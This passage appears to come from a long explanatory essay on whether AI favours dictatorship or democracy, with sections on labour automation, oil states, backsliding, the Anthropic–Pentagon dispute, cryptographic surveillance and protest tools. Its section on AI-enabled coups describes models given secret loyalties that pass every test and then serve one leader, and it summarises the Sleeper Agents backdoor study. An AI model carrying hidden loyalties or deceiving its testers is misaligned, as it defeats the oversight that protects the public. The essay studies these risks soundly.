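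Boix expected poorer countries to do worse. If robots remove the need for cheap labour, companies may move their factories back to the rich countries where their customers live. Countries that have industrialised by exporting could then lose jobs and part of their middle class, and lack the money to compensate the people affected. He thought this would weaken the democracies among them and make the dictatorships less likely to democratise.

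*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a later paper from the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, is more pessimistic. Von Knebel reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, and concluded that the automation of labour, with the inequality it may bring, threatens them most. He thought automated armies and easier repression play only "a contributing role". His reasons resemble Garfinkel's, but he gave more weight to war. European governments passed many of their voting reforms around major wars, when they needed citizens to fight and pay taxes.

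His ranking is a judgement about the literature, since he had no common scale for measuring the two threats. He also chose to study transitions that leaders began or helped along, and set revolutions aside. That choice probably makes the fear of revolt, and the machines that might remove it, look less important. By Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning, the two threats are hard to rank because the loss of labour matters most once rulers can easily use force.

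Boix and von Knebel also disagree about whether AI capital can move. Boix was thinking of digital know-how, which can cross a border in seconds. Von Knebel considered the possibility that data and computing power will resemble oil, which stays where it is. Each may be right about part of the industry, because a company can copy its software abroad but a government can seize a data centre. If capital can escape, elites have less to fear from voters partly because voters can tax them less. This is the race to cut taxes and welfare that Dafoe worried about.

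### The oil states

By late 2026 no country could run without most of its workers, so nobody could test the argument directly. The nearest comparison is a state funded by oil, whose government can collect a large income without taxing many citizens or depending much on their work. As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem "the intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that supposedly afflicts countries rich in minerals.

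In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He proposed three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax little and spend generously, so people demand less of a say. These governments can also afford larger security forces. And oil wealth doesn't move people into the industrial and service jobs that usually accompany democratisation.

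Only the first and third of these concern citizens' place in the economy. Von Knebel mentions another explanation, that oil deposits can't be moved abroad, so their owners have good reason to fear voters. If this is the main cause, AI companies that can move abroad might not have the same effect as oil, even if they employed nobody.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the whole finding in 2011. They argued that oil countries already differed from others before they produced oil. The Gulf states, for example, were not democracies when drilling began. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry and took most of the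 profits.

If Andersen and Ross are right, who owns the AI matters a great deal. A ruler who nationalises it may gain the independence of an oil monarch. If private companies own it and pay most of the taxes, he depends on them instead of on workers. Their owners may want courts and a legislature to protect them from him. Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that newly rich groups have often supported democracy for this reason. But the owners could also settle for a legislature that only they control.

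*Resolving the automation paradox* gives Norway as a counterexample. Norway was already a rich democracy when it found oil in 1969. Its government invests the oil money in a public fund, and its voters have kept their power. This suggests that income that doesn't depend on workers may do more to help a dictatorship survive than to threaten an established democracy.

Oil states also show that rulers who don't need their citizens' work may still look after them. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that governments funded by AI will lose their incentive to do so, and claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries with free public health care for citizens. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130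 billion in extra spending. He evidently still feared a revolt. In Equatorial Guinea, by contrast, Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979 and most people remain poor despite the oil.

The Gulf monarchies still depend on workers, but in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners hold roughly nine in ten jobs, and the government can deport them if they strike. This makes the comparison with AI closer in one respect, because the workers have little power and citizens do little of the work. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that provide for their citizens in this way might be the most stable of all.

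### Could citizens keep their influence without work?

In a democracy, people who already have a vote don't need to be useful to the economy to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Pensioners are safer than a whole population without work would be, since they have working relatives and most younger voters expect to grow old.

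Rich democracies have also rarely broken down. Boix counted 69 democracies that turned into dictatorships between 1800 and 2007, none with an income above $10,000 a head. V-Dem has since reclassified Hungary, which is richer than that, as an autocracy. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), a draft by Daniel Treisman, estimates from historical data that the risk of breakdown in the United States is extremely low. Elections may also correct some of the damage from automation, because politicians who ignore a large group of unemployed voters can lose office. But every country in these data needed its workers, so the data can't show how much that need protected democracy.

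Growth might make it cheap to support people without jobs. If output per head rose tenfold, a government could give everyone today's average income for a tenth of the total. Garfinkel suggested that very rich people might mind such taxes less. But a dictator could offer the same income without the vote, and people who depended on it for food and rent would be easier to control. In 1937 Leon Trotsky wrote that where the state is the only employer, the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat becomes "who does not obey shall not eat". A state that paid everyone's income could easily enforce this rule with software. Controlling people's incomes is a more direct route to totalitarian control than workers losing the power to strike, and it involves central direction of the economy, which Dafoe left out.

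Boix proposed giving everyone capital instead. Each person would receive a sum at birth, paid for by a tax on robots, and as an adult could spend the returns but not the capital. *Superintelligence Strategy (2025)* goes further and describes an arrangement meant to give people economic leverage like that which workers now have because they can withhold their labour. Ordinary shares would not provide this leverage, because shareholders can't stop the machines by staying at home. Owners also depend on courts to protect their property from the ruler.

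Dafoe thought it might be easier to agree on redistribution early, while nobody knows who will end up with the wealth. Making the agreement last is harder. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans do no work for the dividend that they could withhold in protest, but they could still vote, and the governor abandoned his campaign for re-election two years later.

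## Could a democracy become totalitarian this way?

A dictator who buys better surveillance already has a police force that serves him, but in a democracy, someone would have to get past the courts, the press and the voters before he could use such tools to stay in power. Dafoe covered this in one phrase, warning that AI could expose democracies to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". He may have meant the three terms only as a list, but they could also describe successive stages.

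| Stage | What happens | Who can still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Backsliding | An elected government weakens the courts, the press and the bodies that run elections | Voters, judges, members of parliament |
| Capture | A leader or small group gains power that no election or court can take away | Soldiers, officials and crowds who refuse to obey |
| Consolidation | The new rulers remove the people and organisations that could overthrow them | Rivals inside the regime, foreign armies |

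Dafoe did not explain how a country would get from one stage to the next, or why it would become totalitarian rather than a milder dictatorship. Backsliding often goes no further. Poland's government weakened the courts after 2015, but it lost an election in 2023 and left office. An army can also seize power overnight in a country with no earlier backsliding.

### How elected leaders weaken democracy

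"On Democratic Backsliding" (2016), by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, describes six ways of damaging democracy. Three had become rarer since the Cold War: coups by officers who mean to stay in power, coups by elected presidents who suspend the constitution all at once, and blatant fraud on election day. The other three had persisted or spread. Some coup leaders now promise early elections. Some governments manipulate elections long before anyone votes, such as by keeping opponents off television. Some elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, which Bermeo called executive aggrandizement. Her examples of this include Turkey and Ecuador. A parliament or a referendum usually approves each change, so opponents can rarely point to the moment when democracy ended.

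*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, cites a 2024 V-Dem report that found 42 countries becoming more autocratic. In "How Democracies Prevail" (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues used V-Dem's data to study how such declines end. They counted 59 declines since 1993, of which 36 had ended in the breakdown of democracy. Of the democracies that had begun a serious decline since 1900, only about one in five avoided breakdown.

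These figures depend on experts' ratings, which Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned in "Measuring Democratic Backsliding" (2024). They looked at more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline. The experts may simply have become more pessimistic. The dispute is about the global average, and neither side denies that democracy has broken down in particular countries.

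AI would help more with some of the steps Bermeo described than with others. A leader who wants to weaken the courts needs votes in parliament and friendly judges. AI can't provide friendly judges, and covert persuasion by chatbots has so far won over few voters.

AI could make it much easier for an elected leader to punish opponents legally. Tax codes and business regulations are so long that a determined investigator can find a violation in many people's affairs, and critics have been fairly safe mainly because investigators have little time. If a thorough audit takes 40 hours, an agency with 100 auditors who each work 1,800 hours a year can do 4,500 audits a year. If software did all but the last hour of each audit, the same staff could do 180,000, enough to cover every donor to the opposition in many countries. The violations would be real, so a judge might find nothing wrong with any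 single case.

Software might also replace officials who resist. A leader who wants to misuse the tax office depends on civil servants, some of whom delay, leak or resign, much as some soldiers refuse to shoot. AI is much closer to being able to do an auditor's job than a soldier's.

### Why backsliding usually stops short of totalitarianism

Most elected leaders who have destroyed democracy in recent decades still hold elections and rig them. In Venezuela in July 2024, the electoral authority declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, although tallies the opposition collected from polling stations showed he had lost by a wide margin. His government jailed many opponents but did not try to control most of private life.

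Germany is the best-known democracy to become totalitarian. From 1930 its chancellors governed largely by emergency decree because parliament was deadlocked. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. On 23 March parliament gave his cabinet the power to make laws without it, and by 14 July the Nazis were the only legal party. When President Hindenburg died in August 1934, Hitler took over the president's powers and the army swore an oath to him personally. Capture and consolidation together took about 18 months. Czechoslovakia's communists won 38% of the vote in a free election in 1946, gained control of the police through the interior ministry, and took full power in February 1948.

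Both parties planned to remake society before they took office, and both had a large membership to help. Few of the leaders who are weakening democracy today have such a plan or such a membership. Guriev and Treisman argue that many of them would rather look like competent managers.

AI might change this by making control cheaper. A ruler with no ideology used to have little reason to pay for an informer in every workplace. If software did the work for almost nothing, he might start watching churches, then unions, then universities, because each could one day shelter opponents. He could end up with nearly total control without having sought it. But cheap surveillance would also let him see which groups were harmless and could safely be left alone. No past dictatorship had such tools, so we can't tell from history which effect would be stronger.

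### AI-enabled coups

The fullest account of how capture might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. Hadshar had also helped with the 2018 agenda. The three argue that seizing power today requires help from many people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and that AI able to do their jobs would remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

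| Route | Who could use it | What it requires | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to one leader | A head of government or military commander | AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and the authority to decide whom it obeys | Rules that government AI must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup; several independent suppliers |
| AI systems with secret loyalties | The head of an AI company, or others able to tamper with its models | A way to hide the loyalty from testers, and wide use of the model in the army or government | Outside audits, strong security, and checks on who can alter a model |
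| Exclusive access to very powerful AI | A few people in a company or government | A large lead over everyone else, and little oversight of how they use it | Sharing the strongest systems with several groups, and keeping records of their use |

A president might take the first route by automating the army and having the machines put his orders above the law. He could justify the automation by citing a foreign rival's progress. He might not have to automate the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out.

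A secret loyalty would be harder to spot. A company's head could train a model to behave well in every test but serve him once the army was using it. If the company also used that model to build its successors, the model might pass the loyalty on to them. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) offers some evidence that testers could miss such a loyalty. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. But the researchers planted a simple trigger, which is much easier than teaching a model to plan a coup.

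In the last route, a few people might be the first to have AI that is better than any human at strategy, hacking and weapons design. They could use huge numbers of copies of it to gain power, while their opponents had only human advisers.

The report helps to explain Dafoe's prediction that leaders especially would gain. It also suggests how capture could lead directly to consolidation. A group that took power with an army of machines would still have that army afterward, and would owe nothing to generals who might later turn on it. If machines also did most of the work, strikes would not threaten it much either. The new regime would not necessarily be totalitarian, since its leaders might want only money or safety from prosecution, but few people could stop them if they wanted more.

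The proposed safeguards work better against a sudden coup than against slow backsliding. A machine that obeys the law would refuse to arrest parliament but would enforce a law that a compliant parliament had passed, and Bermeo's aggrandizing leaders mostly work through such laws. Requiring machines to obey the law would therefore protect a democracy only while its courts and parliament were still independent. Buying from several suppliers is a safeguard that doesn't depend on what the law says, although a government that controls the budget can choose its suppliers.

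### Amodei's essay

Dafoe's footnote also thanked Dario Amodei, who later became the head of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In his January 2026 essay *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million of them, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. One of his five worries is that a dictator or a rogue company would use this country to dominate the world.

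Three of his tools match Dafoe's: autonomous weapons, surveillance, and propaganda aimed at individuals. He did not list lie detection, but he expected AI to identify a government's opponents even if they never voiced their opposition, which would serve much the same purpose. His main addition is an AI strategist that would advise a state on war, diplomacy, and the economy.

He was also more specific about who might misuse these tools than Dafoe, who had written only of elites, corporations and governments. He was most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

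Amodei wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thought autonomous weapons had legitimate uses but needed strict oversight, because a handful of people might be able to run a drone army. This leaves a difficult problem unsolved, since drones built to deter China could also be sent into an American city. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because his company sells AI to governments.

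### The Pentagon and Anthropic

His company was by then disputing two of these uses with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

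On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he might label it a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from defence work, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it.

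Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, Amodei wrote to the department that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Any rule that limits AI to lawful uses has this weakness. Officials may be free to buy or collect many separate pieces of data about people, but the lawmakers who allowed that did not expect software to combine them into a full record of everyone's life.

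The government's case also rests on democratic control. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that authority over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argued that a company is free to criticise the department and turn down its business. But he thought a crucial supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product creates uncertainty for the military (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

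The department also said that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. That concern is close to the secret-loyalty route, with the company as the threat. Anthropic's fear is closer to the route in which machines serve a leader without question.

On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The judge added that the department is free to choose its suppliers.

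On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a parallel order under a different law. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

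The case is weak evidence that the United States is becoming totalitarian. Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance, and wanting unrestricted access does not prove a plan to abuse it. But the case does show how little a supplier's conditions can achieve. Anthropic's two bans were only clauses in a contract, and the company could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. Several federal agencies also obeyed the president's order within days, cutting off access to Claude six months before the California court ruled against the government. Officials might be slower, though, to obey an order to spy on the opposition than one to cancel a software subscription.

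### Surveillance by elected governments

Elected governments already use AI to watch people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six systems, four of them in countries that hold competitive elections.

- **United States:** the company Flock Safety runs number-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities.
- **United Kingdom:** 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, under a patchwork of recommendations instead of a dedicated law.
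- **Netherlands:** Amsterdam tested software called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud.
- **Israel:** the army used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. It was wrong about 10% of the time, and analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target.

The other two systems are in Xinjiang and Moscow. The Moscow case is the most relevant to backsliding, because it shows how a ruler can use a convenient service against his opponents. The city introduced facial recognition for paying metro fares. By 2022, police had reportedly used it to detain 141 people for protesting, and they arrested some former protesters before public holidays to keep them off the streets. A democracy that builds a similar system for good reasons would leave it to every later government, including one that wanted to misuse it.

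Sania and colleagues found weak oversight and the merging of separate databases in both democracies and autocracies. But they looked only for features that help authoritarian rule, leaving those that restrain it to later research, and they chose systems with plenty of public documentation. Their study therefore can't show whether democracies misuse such tools as much as autocracies do. Amsterdam's was the only one of these systems that officials formally dismantled, after audits found that it wrongly flagged foreigners more often.

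Barez and colleagues argue that courts and parliaments offer only partial resistance where security or commercial interests are involved. Robert Trager, another scholar whom Dafoe thanked in 2018, co-authored the paper. Their examples include SyRI, a secret Dutch system that scored people for welfare fraud. They say that members of parliament learned of such scoring systems only after leaks. A Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020 because it violated the right to private life, but by then the system had been in use for several years.

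### Courts, states and rival firms

The political scientist Kurt Weyland thinks democracies are more resilient than many people alarmed about backsliding believe. In *Democracy's Resilience to Populism's Threat* (2024), he examined 40 populist governments in Latin America and Europe between 1985 and 2020 and found that only seven destroyed democracy. Those seven succeeded only where institutions were already weak and an unusual opportunity, such as a severe crisis or an oil boom, gave the leader overwhelming support. Weyland considered the United States well protected by its divided powers and a constitution that is very hard to amend.

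His figure of seven in 40 looks far more reassuring than the one in five democracies that Boese and her colleagues found to survive. But he counted from when a populist took office, while they counted only from when democracy had declined substantially. Both figures could be right if most populists never do much damage and those who do usually go on to end democracy.

The evidence is strongest for courts as a safeguard. Boese and her colleagues found that democracies with strong judicial limits on the executive were more resilient. Wealth made a decline less likely to start but did not help once it was under way. Morse (2026) points out in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. He expects it to rehear the Anthropic case. But courts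 are slow and tend to defer to the government in wartime. When the panel refused in April to suspend the order against Anthropic, it cited the active military conflict as a reason.

Federalism makes capture harder because nobody controls every police force. The United States has about 18,000 law-enforcement agencies, and state and local officials run its elections. A president who wanted to arrest his opponents or rig a national vote would need help from many people who don't work for him. Shared software could weaken this protection. Sania and colleagues report that informal arrangements for sharing number-plate data let federal agencies get around state laws that restrict it. A president would then need the cooperation of only a few people with access to the network, even though thousands of towns own the cameras. Scattered ownership also makes such a network harder to dismantle, because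 no single official can switch it off.

Competition between AI companies is a good defence against exclusive access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly and that keeping it in a few hands would be dangerous in itself. If several companies have similar systems and it takes years to put them to use, a small group is less likely to gain the lead it would need for a coup.

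Competition between AI companies does less to stop a government that wants to buy. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and its rival OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If a government asks five companies for a tool, and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only 17%. A law against such tools would bind all five, but only as long as parliament kept it and the courts enforced it.

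## Could the same technology weaken a dictatorship or protect citizens?

Dafoe thought that AI might help citizens as well as rulers. At the opening of section 4, he suggested three ways it might strengthen democracy: assistants that serve the people who use them, surveillance that makes the authorities more accountable, and software that helps scattered citizens coordinate. In his passage on surveillance, he added a fourth, software that finds criminals without exposing everyone else's data. Each gets a few sentences at most, and the entry on robust totalitarianism doesn't mention any of them.

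### Watching the officials

Dafoe gave no example of surveillance that makes officials accountable. Police body cameras are probably the most familiar example, and their record is mixed. In Washington, D.C., David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned cameras among more than 2,000 officers and detected no effect on how often officers used force or how many complaints they received.

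Part of the problem may be that hardly anyone watches the footage. If 2,000 officers each record four hours a day, a police department would need 1,000 people to watch it all in eight-hour days. Software could search every hour for blows, shots or illegal searches. In a 2018 talk that Dafoe cited, Garfinkel gave another reason to expect automation to make abuse easier to catch. Analysts at the US National Security Agency had looked up their lovers and former partners often enough to have a name for it, "LoveInt". Software has no such personal motive, and it can keep a reliable record of every search.

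Such records protect citizens only if someone independent can read them and act on them. Chinese cities that track their grid workers have made those officials more accountable, but only to their superiors. *Liberty by Design* proposes giving AI to legislatures and courts so they can oversee much more of what a government does, with people still in charge. It advises designing institutions on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. A parliamentary committee that could check every order a ministry issued would seriously obstruct such a leader, at least until his party controlled the committee.

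### Searching data without reading it

Police usually have to collect data before they can search it. Garfinkel compared this to opening every bag to look for a bomb. A sniffer dog is better because the officer learns only whether the bag contains a bomb. Garfinkel thought cryptography could let police search digital records in the same way, without seeing the rest of their contents.

His main example is a search for a bank robber. The police know one person robbed three banks, so they want to know which phones were near all three. Traditionally, they would collect the records of every phone near each bank and look for a number that appears in all three sets. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* describes a case in which the FBI could have obtained the one number it needed without seeing 149,999 others.

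A simplified version of the search, with a different phone company running the mast near each bank, would work like this:

1. Each company scrambles the phone numbers on its list with a secret key and passes the list on.
2. The other two companies add their own scrambling, so that every number on every list has been through all three keys.
3. The companies compare the lists. A phone that was near all three banks produces the same scrambled number on each list.
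4. The companies work together to unscramble that number and give it to the police. The rest stay scrambled.

This works because the order of the keys makes no difference. One way to scramble a number is to raise it to a secret power (the key), divide by a prime number and keep the remainder. For example, suppose the number is 5, the prime is 23, and the keys are 3 and 7. Key 3 turns 5 into 10, and key 7 then turns 10 into 14. If key 7 is used first, it turns 5 into 17, and key 3 then turns 17 into 14 as well. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the keys.

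The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed searches of this kind in 2014. According to the Benton Institute's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* (2014), they combined the cryptography with a system of checks and balances. Garfinkel also described a way to find tax fraud by comparing companies' encrypted accounts, and he believed the Estonian government had used it.

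These methods find exact matches, but finding suspicious behaviour requires judgement. *Safe crime detection* (Trask 2017) proposes using homomorphic encryption for this, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them first. The police would train a neural network to recognise signs of a crime, encrypt it, and send it to wherever the data is. The network would analyse the data there and produce an encrypted result that only the police could read. Encrypting the network also stops criminals from learning which signs it detects. Trask's prototype detected spam, which is much easier to detect than terrorism.

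Heston (2019) described a similar division of labour in *How Cryptography Could Enable Privacy-Preserving Surveillance*. Companies would supply the data, governments would supply the method, and a jointly owned facility would send the authorities a list of suspects.

These safeguards protect innocent people only as far as the test is accurate. Because criminals are rare, even a low rate of false alarms would give the police a long list of innocent names, however good the encryption. The search for the robber's phone produces fewer false alarms, though it might also flag a courier who delivers to all three banks.

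### Why a dictator need not use it

Encryption restricts what the police learn about people who don't match the search, but someone still decides what to search for. If the three phone masts stood near three demonstrations instead of three banks, the police would receive a list of only the most committed protesters. The cryptography works equally well for both searches, though Dafoe hoped that such surveillance could reinforce liberalism and democracy.

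A dictator also has reasons to prefer the old method. He can already demand the records, and he may want to keep them, because a friendship that looks harmless today may interest him next year. He may also want people to know that he is watching. If he adopted the system, the companies or agencies that held the keys could protect people only if they could safely refuse him.

In a democracy, the danger is that a later government will change what the search looks for. Apple announced in 2021 that it would check photographs for known images of child abuse as people uploaded them from their iPhones, using a method related to the search for the robber's phone. Critics objected that a government could order Apple to look for other pictures, such as political posters. Apple abandoned the plan the next year.

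HuffPost warned that spy agencies could also use cryptography to conceal their own activities, and Heston thought that keeping the data and the algorithm apart would make a biased system harder to spot. Garfinkel's partial answer was that an agency can often prove it is following an approved procedure without publishing the procedure, as the computer scientist Joshua Kroll had shown in 2016. This would be valuable where a parliament or court has approved the procedure, but less so under a dictator, who could approve it himself.

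### Personal advisers

Dafoe expected personal AI advisers, which would help citizens take part in politics, to arrive "relatively late" among the major advances in AI. That order now looks wrong. By late 2026, ordinary chatbots could explain a bill, compare party programmes and draft a complaint to a ministry, while lie detection was still unreliable and autonomous weapons had not spread widely. He may still have been right that such advice needs very general AI, since the best chatbots are far more capable than anything in 2018.

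Kenya provides an early example. In May 2024 the government proposed a finance bill that would have raised many taxes. A software developer, Kelvin Onkundi, built a chatbot called Finance Bill GPT that answered questions about the bill. Crowds stormed parliament on 25 June, police shot several people dead, and President William Ruto withdrew the bill the next day. The chatbot did what Dafoe had imagined, but it probably played a small part, because the protesters organised mainly on social media.

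Dafoe wrote of "aligned" assistants, and an assistant helps citizens only if it serves their interests. A dictator can ban foreign chatbots and control what domestic ones write. Each question also leaves a record, which the government could use against a citizen who asks how to organise a strike. A model that runs on her own computer avoids both problems, and people can copy one from a memory stick without using the internet. But many people may not bother to use one. The Beijing students who received free software to get past the censors hardly used it for political news until researchers encouraged them.

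### Promises that depend on other people

Dafoe also thought AI could search social media for people who support a neglected political position and bring them together in a new coalition. His most specific example is an American voter who will back a third-party candidate if 40% of the other voters agree to do the same.

Suppose a district has 1,000 voters, and 450 of them prefer a third candidate but don't want to waste their votes. Each promises to vote for her if at least 400 others will. Software collects the promises and tells people to act on them only if there are enough. With 450 promises, each person can count on 449 others, so they all vote for her, and she wins if the other two candidates split the remaining votes evenly. With only 390 promises, the condition fails and everyone votes as before, so nobody has taken a risk. This scheme needs hardly any AI, though AI could help with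 more complicated conditions, such as a promise that depends on what the candidate says about taxes.

The same method could in principle solve the coordination problem that protects dictators. People could promise to come to a square on Saturday if 100,000 others promise too, and the software could keep their names encrypted until enough people had promised. Garfinkel (2017) suggested in *Recent developments in cryptography and potential long-term consequences* that cryptography might solve coordination problems that existing institutions cannot, though he also discussed several limitations.

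The main difficulty in a dictatorship would be that the police could register 90,000 invented people and wait for 10,000 real ones to join. The software would then announce that enough people had joined, and the real protesters would arrive in a nearly empty square. Organisers could prevent this by checking everyone's identity, but that would create a list of the regime's opponents. Cryptography can let a person prove that she is a citizen without giving her name, but it usually relies on the state to certify who is a citizen, and the state can certify invented people. Software that finds people with neglected opinions would be just as useful to the police as to a party organiser.

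### Protest movements and their tools

Journalists and activists have used AI to protect themselves and to expose officials. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists who feared arrest had two computer-generated presenters read their news. In the United States in 2025, the activist Dominick Skinner said that volunteers had identified at least 20 masked immigration agents by using AI to reconstruct their faces and searching for matching photographs. A reconstructed face is partly a guess, so this method can identify the wrong person.

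Exposing enforcers could matter a great deal in a dictatorship, because a policeman who expects his neighbours to recognise him may be less willing to beat people. After the August 2020 election in Belarus, opponents of Alexander Lukashenko published the names of riot police. In 2021 a group of hackers called the Cyber Partisans broke into government databases that held passport records and police data. Voters had also photographed their ballots for an online platform, Golos, which found evidence of widespread fraud. Lukashenko survived with the support of his security forces and Russia, but the hackers' success shows that surveillance states are vulnerable because a central database of everyone's secrets includes those of the regime's own people.

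The tools for organising don't have to be sophisticated. In September 2025, protests brought down Nepal's government days after it blocked most social media. Young Nepalis then used a chat server with more than 100,000 members to debate who should lead the country. In polls there, they favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister after talks with the president and the army. But Nepal already had competitive elections, and its protesters needed far less protection than Belarusians did.

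Governments can also act against these tools and the people who make them. During protests in November 2019, Iran cut off almost all internet access for about a week while its forces killed hundreds of people. *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* reports that restrictions on political and civil liberties have grown worldwide since 2000. It says much of the increase was in authoritarian countries, where leaders want to make organising harder. Less repressive governments do this too. In 2025 Kenyan police arrested Rose Njeri, who had built a website for emailing objections to that year's finance bill to parliament. A court dismissed the case within weeks. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration agents, after pressure from the Justice Department.

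In these cases, technology gave the most help to people who already had some freedom. Njeri had an independent magistrate, while her counterparts in Belarus went to prison or into exile. A handful of cases can't establish a rule, but these tools could plausibly do more to slow the loss of democracy than to end a dictatorship.

### Adamczewski's objection

Tom Adamczewski, who worked in Dafoe's group, made a more general objection in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), an essay he wrote six months after the agenda. He examined several newer reasons for worrying about AI, including robust totalitarianism, and thought that people had argued for them in less detail than for the older ones about misaligned superintelligence. AI might conceivably destabilise totalitarian systems or help prevent them from arising, so a list of tools that a dictator could use doesn't show that he would gain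 overall. Adamczewski credited many of the essay's ideas to Garfinkel.

In a summary posted with the essay, a reader adds that it was unclear why such dangers were specific to AI rather than common to any important technology. Radio and the telephone also helped both governments and their opponents.

AI might destabilise a dictatorship by misleading the dictator. The political scientist Henry Farrell argued in 2019 that machine learning could make authoritarian governments worse at decisions and less able to correct their errors (quoted in a reader comment on the blog post *1984 finally has arrived*). Suppose two districts contain equally many dissidents, but the police happen to arrest 60 people in one and 40 in the other. If software then sends all the patrols to the first district, the police will make still more arrests there, and the second will look loyal. In a democracy, a newspaper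 or an opposition party might expose the mistake, but a dictator who has silenced them may learn of it only when the second district revolts.

Farrell's mechanism is plausible, but bad decisions often harm the population more than the ruler. Mao's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions, and he died in power. An error would threaten a ruler's hold on power only if it deprived him of his enforcers or the money to pay them.

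Adamczewski was right that the agenda had not shown which side would gain more. Dafoe's counterexamples answer some of his fears better than others. Advisers can counter propaganda, and tools for collective action can help people organise despite surveillance. But organising gives citizens power because rulers need soldiers to obey and workers to work. If machines replaced both, even perfectly organised citizens would have much less bargaining power.

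### The case for watching everyone

Dafoe also wrote in the passage on surveillance that "super-surveillance" could be beneficial, because it could help countries check that others were keeping agreements about AI and could make "stabilization" possible. He used "stabilization" to mean preventing anyone from building technology that could destroy the world.

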